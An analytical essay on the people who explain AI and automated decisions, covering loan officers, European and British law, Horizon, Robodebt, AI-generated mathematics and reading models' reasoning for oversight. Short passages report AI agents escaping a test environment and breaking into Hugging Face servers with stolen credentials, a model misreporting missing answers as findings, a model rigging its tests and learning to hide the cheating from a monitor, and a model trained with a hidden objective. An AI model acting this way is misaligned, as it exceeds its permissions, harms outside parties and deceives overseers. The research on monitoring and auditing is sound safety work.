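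Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked twelve experts to review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including 26 errors the researchers had planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, the bank's officer would doubt 22 wrong decisions and 95 right ones. Silently reversing those decisions would leave 123 errors, while flagging them to the same reviewer would leave about 40. Flagging would help only if the reviewer was right more than 81% of the time. The planted errors were fairly obvious, at least two points off on a five-point scale. The experts caught 55% of those four points off but only 29% of those two points off, so an officer might miss most subtle mistakes.

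Flagging also takes time. If each review lasts half an hour, the 125 reviews in the original example take 62.5 hours, or about three and a half hours for each error avoided. That is worthwhile for a mortgage but probably not for a store card. The time per error falls if more of the doubts are justified. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-aid payments, assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors. Reviewers' skill still mattered. When they corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, compared with 21 when they corrected all of them. Failed corrections still took review time.

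A bank can help its reviewers by choosing what to show them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. An officer might therefore do better to send the reviewer a copy of the customer's receipt than a note saying the system is wrong, since the reviewer could defer to the officer as easily as to the software.

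Overturning a decision should also take no more work than upholding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. If a reviewer has to fill in a long form to approve a loan that the system refused, but can confirm the refusal with one click, the reviewer will uphold some refusals that the officer rightly doubted.

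## Flagging harm without the power to change the decision

A reviewer can correct only the errors that somebody reports, and reporting one was difficult at the American banks where Lee and colleagues interviewed staff. Two branch managers described refusals that took no account of why a customer had gone bankrupt, such as a natural disaster. The managers still had to deal with the customer, but the software gave them few ways to record the reason for the bankruptcy, let alone change the result.

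### Answering for the system's decision

The 16 workers in the study were six doctors, five bank employees and five people who used software for scheduling, recruitment or planning. Each showed the researchers how they used their system at work and discussed it for about an hour and a half. From these interviews, the researchers identified three roles that workplace AI can have.

An AI system is an assistant when it makes suggestions and the worker decides, as with the doctors. It is an arbiter when it decides and the worker has to explain the decision, as at the banks. It is a manager when staff are expected to follow its output, even if it gives no orders. For example, a recruiting director said that once the AI had recommended someone, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

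Lee and colleagues call a worker under an arbiter the explainer-of-record, the person through whom an institution answers for an AI decision. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only say, "I don't know man, I'm sorry". This answer was more honest than the reasons the German consultants invented, but no more useful to the customer.

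The researchers describe the underlying problem as an asymmetry in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the AI. Better explanations would solve only part of this problem. A banker who knows why the system refused a loan still can't fix a mistake, so the researchers also want software that lets staff add circumstances the system missed or have a case corrected.

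A sample of five bank employees is too small to show how common the problem is. Each role also occurred mostly in one sector, so the bankers' difficulties may have come from banking as much as from the arbiter role. The bankers were accountable mainly in that they had to face customers, and the study doesn't report that banks disciplined anyone over a bad refusal.

The blame can be heavier, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who also co-wrote the Sepsis Watch report, described in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve had stuck open, but a light in the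 control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators misread the situation, and much of the blame fell on them.

Explainers are easy to blame in the same way, because they were present and gave the explanation. Any duty to speak up could make this worse. If a bank tells its loan officers to report every mistake they notice, it can later say that an officer should have noticed each mistake the bank missed.

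### What European and British law requires

European law gives people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

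In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that she was entitled to know how the agency had reached its result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, explains that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as the rerun without the missed payment did for the points-based credit score. The judgment itself, on the legal website BAILII, adds that complexity doesn't excuse the agency from explaining. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

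The court based this on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision. A made-up reason defeats that purpose. But the duty to explain falls on the controller, the organisation that determines how and why it uses personal data. The ruling gives the employee at the counter no right to say that the explanation is wrong. That employee may not work for the organisation that can explain the score, since in this case one company refused the contract and another had calculated the score.

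The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving explainers a right to dissent. Its rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers high-risk systems, including those banks use to judge creditworthiness. Developers must build these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output. A companion rule, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires organisations that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

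However, deployers choose the overseers. A radiologist who makes the final diagnosis might well qualify as one, but a bank could assign oversight to a small team at head office and leave its loan officers with no more power than before. Article 26 also requires the deployer, not the employee, to tell the provider and the authorities about certain risks and to suspend use of the system. This duty could still make a loan officer's warning more effective, because it begins when the deployer has "reason to consider" that such a risk exists, and a bank with a written warning on file would find it harder to claim it had no such reason.

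None of this applies yet. A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. High-risk systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit model in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to appoint an overseer for it under the Act.

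The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by a decision the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. Because the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 is useful mainly where a person makes the decision with an AI's help.

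Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions. Article 86 therefore seems to be in force, but its effect for now is doubtful because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The GDPR may change too. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* in August that the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend it.

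Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published guidance called *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*. It puts the main responsibility for explaining AI decisions on the organisation, even if the organisation bought the system from someone else. It warns that staff without enough training and support may not be able to give accurate explanations. But it describes front-line staff as people who weigh the AI's result against other evidence and then decide how to proceed, which loan officers under an arbiter don't do. It also has no procedure for an employee who thinks the explanation is wrong. The guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, so the ICO could add one.

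None of these rules gives people a duty or a right to dissent solely because they explain AI outputs. Article 14 will help explainers whom a deployer appoints as overseers. Other explainers will depend on their employer's policies, any professional code that covers them, and whistleblower law.

### What a duty to flag would involve

An employer or professional body could fill this gap by requiring explainers to tell someone with the power to act when they have specific evidence that an output, or the reason given for it, is seriously wrong or harmful. This duty to flag would end once the explainer had told the right person and answered any questions. Without that limit, the duty would create another crumple zone, with explainers blamed for decisions they had no power to change.

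The officer would have a duty to flag the problem if a receipt showed that a customer had made a payment the bank recorded as missed, or if a manager told the officer to give customers a reason the officer knew was false. Surprise at a refusal would not be enough, because a useful model will sometimes detect things that officers miss. Failing to understand the model would not be enough either, because officers rarely understand it and would have to flag nearly everything.

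#### How sure to be

As the earlier arithmetic showed, an officer can reasonably ask for an internal review without thinking the decision is probably wrong. The officer should be surer before telling a customer that the system made a mistake, because the customer may turn down another lender while waiting for the bank to reverse its decision. The officer needs even stronger evidence to raise the problem outside the organisation, because a false alarm may expose confidential records and harm people who did nothing wrong.

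Officers can sometimes be very confident that there is a problem without knowing how the model works. Suppose the bank's own checks show that 2% of the missed payments on its files are mistakes. In one month an officer handles 40 refusals that cite a missed payment, and six of the customers prove that they paid. The officer would expect fewer than one such mistake in 40. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 7,000. They most likely have a common cause, such as a batch of payments that the bank failed to record, and the bank could search for everyone else affected.

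Explainers should therefore report patterns as well as individual cases. In the study by Lee and colleagues, workers under an AI manager also needed to see patterns. One restaurant worker wanted to know why a colleague was "always, always at the bar", which an explanation of a single shift wouldn't have answered.

#### Whom to tell

The officer should first write to whoever can change the decision and attach the evidence. A report about a pattern should go to the team that runs the model and to someone who didn't build it, such as the bank's compliance department. The Dutch intelligence officers took their evidence about burglary times only to the data scientists whose method was in question.

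The officer should tell the customer the system's decision, the reason given for it and any evidence that appears to contradict that reason. The officer should also say whether the bank is reviewing the decision and how the customer can personally request a review. A sentence such as "The system's report lists a missed payment in March, but your receipt suggests you made it, so I've asked for a review" covers most of this without promising a loan.

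Banks may reasonably object to officers sharing every suspicion about the model with customers. A vague remark that "the system's been odd lately" could alarm customers who were refused for good reasons. So a bank could ask its officers to report a suspected pattern only internally for a short time while it investigates. It couldn't reasonably ask them to give a false reason for a refusal, or to hide the customer's right to a review. It also shouldn't ask them to stay silent until the customer can no longer do anything about the harm, for example because the deadline to appeal has passed.

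#### When to go outside

Healthcare interpreters try milder steps before they report harm, and that order suits explainers too. An officer should normally go to a regulator only if the harm is serious and continuing, and the people inside the organisation who could stop it have had a fair chance to and haven't. The officer can skip the internal step if those people are concealing the problem or waiting would let the harm happen. Even then, the officer should go to a body that can act and disclose no more than it needs. For example, a regulator investigating unrecorded payments needs dates and account numbers, but a journalist usually doesn't.

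The main practical danger is defensive flagging. Officers who fear blame for staying silent may flag every refusal, and reviewers then can't use the flags to identify which cases deserve attention. A bank can reduce this by judging officers on whether they reported the evidence they had, not on whether they caught every error. It should also answer each flag by a fixed date and tell the officer whether the doubt was right, so that officers learn how reliable their doubts are.

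### Horizon: the expert who explained the system to juries

The British Post Office scandal is a hard test for such a duty, because people reported problems and their reports made little difference for years. The software involved, Horizon, was a conventional accounting system rather than AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and it kept the accounts of thousands of local post offices. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually expected the sub-postmaster who ran the branch to pay. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon's figures.

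The sub-postmasters were in a moral crumple zone. They had to answer for losses in a system they couldn't investigate, and many recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble. Someone who could see calls from many branches would have known that this was false.

Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, explained Horizon to the courts. In October 2010 he gave evidence for the prosecution at the trial of Seema Misra, whose branch in Surrey had a shortfall of about £74,000. Shortly before, he had written a note about a fault in Horizon that made discrepancies disappear from some branches' accounts. A copy reached the Post Office's lawyers days before the trial, but Misra's defence never received it. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her, while she was pregnant, to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

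In Jenkins's defence, the fault was in a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, and another bug did come up at her trial. But a duty to flag wouldn't have required him to believe that a bug had caused her losses. The jury had to decide whether it could trust Horizon's figures, and he knew of a recent fault that bore on this. That was reason enough to tell the court and let her own expert judge whether it was relevant.

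English law imposed a stricter duty on Jenkins than any proposed here. An expert witness's duty to the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had broken this duty by failing to disclose bugs he knew about. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. If so, the rule failed partly because the Post Office relied on his evidence without telling him what the rule required.

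Pressure from the client can also change an explanation before the recipient hears it. In 2006 a Post Office employee objected to a draft witness statement in which Jenkins called system failures normal, because this seemed like an admission that a failure might have caused the loss. A bank might likewise object if a loan officer's wording made its model sound unreliable.

Horizon also shows the limits of reporting a problem internally. The note on the fault reached lawyers who could have disclosed it. Clarke put his warning in writing, and the Post Office stopped using Jenkins as a witness, but lawyers for convicted sub-postmasters didn't see the warning until 2020. Both documents went to people working for the side that had brought the prosecutions. When the recipient of a warning has that much to lose from it, an explainer also needs a way to report the problem to someone independent,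 and the affected person has to learn of it while knowing about it can still help them, which for Misra meant before the verdict.

In 2015 Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC's *Panorama* that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. He later testified in the sub-postmasters' civil case, in which the High Court found in 2019 that Horizon's bugs had caused shortfalls. But he had left Fujitsu in 2004, and most of the prosecutions were over by the time he spoke publicly.

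### Robodebt: a warning that reached the top

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also wasn't AI, automatically compared people's tax records with the income they had reported while receiving welfare. If a person hadn't supplied more detailed evidence, it spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The scheme would spread their A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The government would then demand benefits back as if they had concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. Staff could see the mistake without understanding a complicated model. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

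Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the department that ran the scheme, saw that it was charging people for debts they didn't owe. In early 2017 she wrote to the head of the department with detailed examples, expecting her to be horrified. Officials replied, but the scheme carried on, and Taylor retired that year. In November 2019, in a case brought by a woman with a disputed debt, the government finally conceded that it had no lawful basis for raising debts this way.

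Taylor did almost everything a duty to flag could require. She had specific evidence and sent it in writing to someone with the power to stop the harm. Her case suggests that a deployer should have to answer the substance of a warning and send a copy to somebody outside the chain of command. Even that may not be enough if the outside body depends on the deployer for its facts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined Robodebt in 2017, but a royal commission later found that officials had misled the office about the scheme's legality. If employees can speak to such a body directly, it has a way to check what their managers say.

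### OpenAI: when the evaluator is an outsider

People who explain AI systems to independent evaluators have a different problem, because their employer may have invited the evaluators in but still restrict what staff can tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

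The dispute followed an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that how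 OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say publicly what they had shared.

These accounts don't establish who was right. That depends on what the researchers disclosed and what OpenAI had authorised them to disclose. Evaluators can't do their job if the staff who understand the system are afraid to talk to them, but a company can have good reasons to withhold some information, such as security weaknesses or another firm's data, even from an evaluator it has invited.

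A company could prevent much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an investigation begins, what staff may show the evaluator and who decides doubtful cases. That person shouldn't be responsible for the product being investigated. Staff should also be able to tell the evaluator that they are withholding something, even if they can't say what it is. The evaluator could then ask the company for it and report any refusal.

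### Who is protected

Whistleblower laws protect some explainers who take their concerns further, but these laws mostly cover reports of law-breaking or danger, not reports that an output is merely wrong.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is the broadest of the relevant laws. It protects workers who report breaches of EU law in fields that include data protection, consumer protection and financial services, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They may report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority. They may also go public in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act within the deadline, usually three months, or when the public is in imminent danger. An employer can't remove that protection by calling the information a trade secret if the worker reasonably believed they had to disclose it to reveal the breach.

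Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, and the EU didn't postpone it. Until December 2027, though, a bank that appoints no overseer for its credit model isn't breaking Article 26, so an officer can't report it for breaching that article. An officer who reports that the bank gives customers false reasons for automated refusals is in a stronger position, because the GDPR already applies.

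British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or a miscarriage of justice. Horizon closely fits the last of these. Workers need the least evidence to tell their employer. To tell a regulator, they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and the conditions for going to the press are stricter still. The duty to flag proposed here follows much the same order.

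The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers, only separate laws for areas such as securities fraud. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects employees at frontier AI companies whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The permitted recipients don't include private evaluators such as METR, and SB 53 doesn't cover loan officers. Another California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected law-breaking to a government agency or a manager.

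These laws are much less help to an explainer who speaks to the person affected. A loan officer who tells a customer "I think the system got this wrong" hasn't reported anything to an authority, and may not know of any breach of the law. In many places the bank could discipline the officer, although this may be the warning most likely to help that customer. Banks can remove this risk without new legislation by stating in their policies that officers may tell customers about specific evidence of an error and will not be punished for an honest mistake.

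## Explaining outputs that surpass the explainer's own ability

Colleen Taylor could see Robodebt's mistake because the arithmetic was simple, and a loan officer can spot a false entry by looking at a receipt. People who explain an AI's mathematics can rarely check it so easily. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down after a finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published about two weeks later, reported that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, at a pace that had surprised the company's own mathematicians.

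OpenAI also released a formal version of the proof, which a computer can check step by step. The company publishes many of its formal proofs in Lean, a programming language designed for such checking. A person can hardly read a long formal proof, since a million lines would take about 116 days at ten seconds a line without sleep. A computer can therefore confirm that a proof is correct long before anyone understands why it works.

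### What is left to criticise

An explainer who can't judge whether an output is correct can still ask whether it answers the question people had, what it means and what follows from it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 raised all three questions.

The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves three true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that beats any such limit once *n* is large enough. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational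 Complexity, gives the main factor in the algorithm's running time as 2 raised to the power *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), with an unstated constant in the exponent.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a person has to check that this statement is the one people care about. Here the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper. Both refute the hypothesis, but an explainer would be wrong to say that a computer had checked the paper's exact running time.

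The formula also shows how little the algorithm helps in practice. The table uses an assumed constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms.

| Number of variables | log log *n* / √(log *n*) | Steps, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 4/4 = 1 | 2ⁿ, no better than trying everything |
| 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2^(0.75*n*) |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 8/16 = 0.5 | 2^(0.5*n*) |

Real problems have far fewer than 10¹⁹ variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method people already use to solve such problems.

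Fortnow warns against two mistakes about what the result implies. Researchers had shown that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Those results have lost their support, but the problems may still be hard. The algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A consultant who told a delivery company that route planning had become easier would be misreporting a correct theorem. Fortnow could point this out even though he wrote at the time that he had not verified the proof himself.

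A result can also change how much people should trust their other beliefs. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old note on why researchers believed that certain problems had no fast algorithm. The first reason given was that many people had looked for one and failed, with the caveat that this was not mathematical evidence. That reason is weaker now that AI has succeeded on a different problem where many people had failed.

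### Writing an account that people can follow

As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

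Fortnow told the story because people were complaining about how badly OpenAI had written the 712 mathematics papers it released on 6 October 2026, and he thought they were forgetting how messy human proofs can be. OpenAI had promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to improve its exposition and citations in future and to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. It also said that the average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If a specialist needed a week to understand and write up each paper, the whole release would take about 15 years of work. Somebody therefore has to decide which results are worth explaining, and a proof checker can't help with that decision.

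On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and a different approach. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to turn the data into understanding. Fortnow reported approvingly that it would work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Impagliazzo, Paturi and the theorist Ryan Williams. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis, so they should know better than almost anyone what depended on it.

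The phrase "raw research data" is accurate, because a correct manuscript may explain very little. Publishing results in this form also leaves much of the hardest work to people outside the company. When a company chooses its own explainers, readers may reasonably wonder whether those explainers will say that a celebrated result doesn't matter much. The worry is smaller here than at a bank, because the proofs are public and anyone can write a rival account.

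Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler refutation of ETH. Both aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof a month later that they call "elementary and self-contained".

By the conduit standard, these papers are full of omissions and substitutions. They convey the fact that the hypothesis is false, but not everything OpenAI's paper claims or how its model reached the result. This is acceptable because the writers present the proofs as their own and readers can check them. Any valid proof serves someone who asks why a theorem is true. A loan officer can't substitute explanations in this way, because a customer who asks why the bank refused a loan wants the bank's reason, not another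 that would also have justified a refusal.

A large part of explaining is leaving things out. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses a well-known proof that depends on a computer being able to do some simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time. Fortnow found this so obvious that he had not mentioned it in his own account of the proof, yet it is very complicated to establish in Lean. Relaying every line of a Lean proof would be accurate but almost useless, so someone who turns one into ordinary mathematics, as Nat Sothanaphan did for a problem posed by Paul Erdős, has to decide which steps contain the idea and which are needed only for the computer to check the proof.

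AI can also help explain such outputs. Fortnow thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, and suggests asking an AI for help when a step is hard to follow. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and formalise their sketches, although they say the main ideas were their own. An AI's explanation of a proof is safer to use than its explanation of a refused loan, because a reader can check each step of the argument.

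Attribution still matters, because readers need to know whether anyone can answer their questions. The website Hexagon's listing for Anthropic's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), is a good example. Its labels include "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

### When an expert and an AI disagree

Most outputs don't come with a machine-checked proof, so an explainer who thinks a better-performing system has made a mistake needs another way to tell who is right. Two tests from late 2026 seem to support opposite approaches.

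For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with answers, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once corrected, these solutions all agreed with Astra's.

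If there were four of these cases, Astra and the specialists would have disagreed on five problems, and the specialists would have been wrong on four of them. Overruling Astra each time would have corrected one mistake and introduced four. When a system is this accurate, an expert's disagreement is a reason to check both answers but a poor reason to replace the system's answer.

The checking was worth doing, even though it mostly exposed human errors. An explainer with less skill at the calculation could also have caught some of the other systems' mistakes by comparing the solution with the question. Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper although the problem specified different data, and two weaker models used formulas for five dimensions in a problem about four.

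The problems were all calculations with a definite answer, and most needed only known methods. Chandra and colleagues judged from their own experience, without measuring it, that current systems are much worse at choosing problems, because the systems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting and don't readily switch to a more promising question.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested this more open kind of work by giving six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. They stress that this is a failure, since they would have rejected or revised every piece of work that fell short. Newer models also failed in November. Hong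 reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six tested, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task.

In one failure in the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A reader less skilled than Astra at programming experiments could still have doubted this finding by asking why so many answers were missing.

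Epoch's results don't show that people are better than models at everything the group does. Staff wrote the standard, and some of it probably reflects house style. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the ones that remain, however good they become.

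Together, the two tests suggest that how much to trust a correction depends on what it corrects. An editor who says a chart is too crowded for Epoch's readers knows those readers and can probably be believed, but one who says a number in the chart is wrong should have to show the calculation. In physics, too, a correction is much more credible when it identifies the faulty step, because another person or AI can then check that step without redoing the whole problem.

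### Reading a model's reasoning for oversight

Some people read an AI's written reasoning or internal workings to find out whether the AI is safe. On 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* from OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. These arrangements should make it easier for assessors to speak up, but how much they can learn depends on how well people can interpret a model.

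These readers have no equivalent of Lean. A computer can check a mathematical proof because mathematicians can state exactly what the proof must establish, but nobody knows how to state "this model will not deceive its users" in a form a computer could check in the same way.

Evidence suggests that people are poor at interpreting a model's written reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which earlier step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. The researchers had determined the answers by changing the text and measuring the effect. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when most participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 42% of the time. This problem is different from models leaving influences out of their reasoning, because here the influential step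 was in the text.

Noticing a plan to cheat is easier than working out which step caused which. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that sometimes rigged its programming tests and often wrote openly that it intended to. Another AI monitoring the model caught far more of the cheating when it saw the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would object to, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't cheat if developers have trained it to produce such reasoning.

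People who examine models' internal workings have had some success. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, to do whatever it believed the programs that scored its answers would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three teams could examine its internals and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. The successful teams combined several methods, so their success doesn't show that examining the internals would have been enough.

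All three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be easier or harder to read. Planting a flaw is still the closest substitute for a proof checker here, because the researchers know the right answer in advance. To learn how much to trust a reader's warnings, the researchers would also have to give the reader some models with no planted flaw and count how often the reader still reports a hidden aim.
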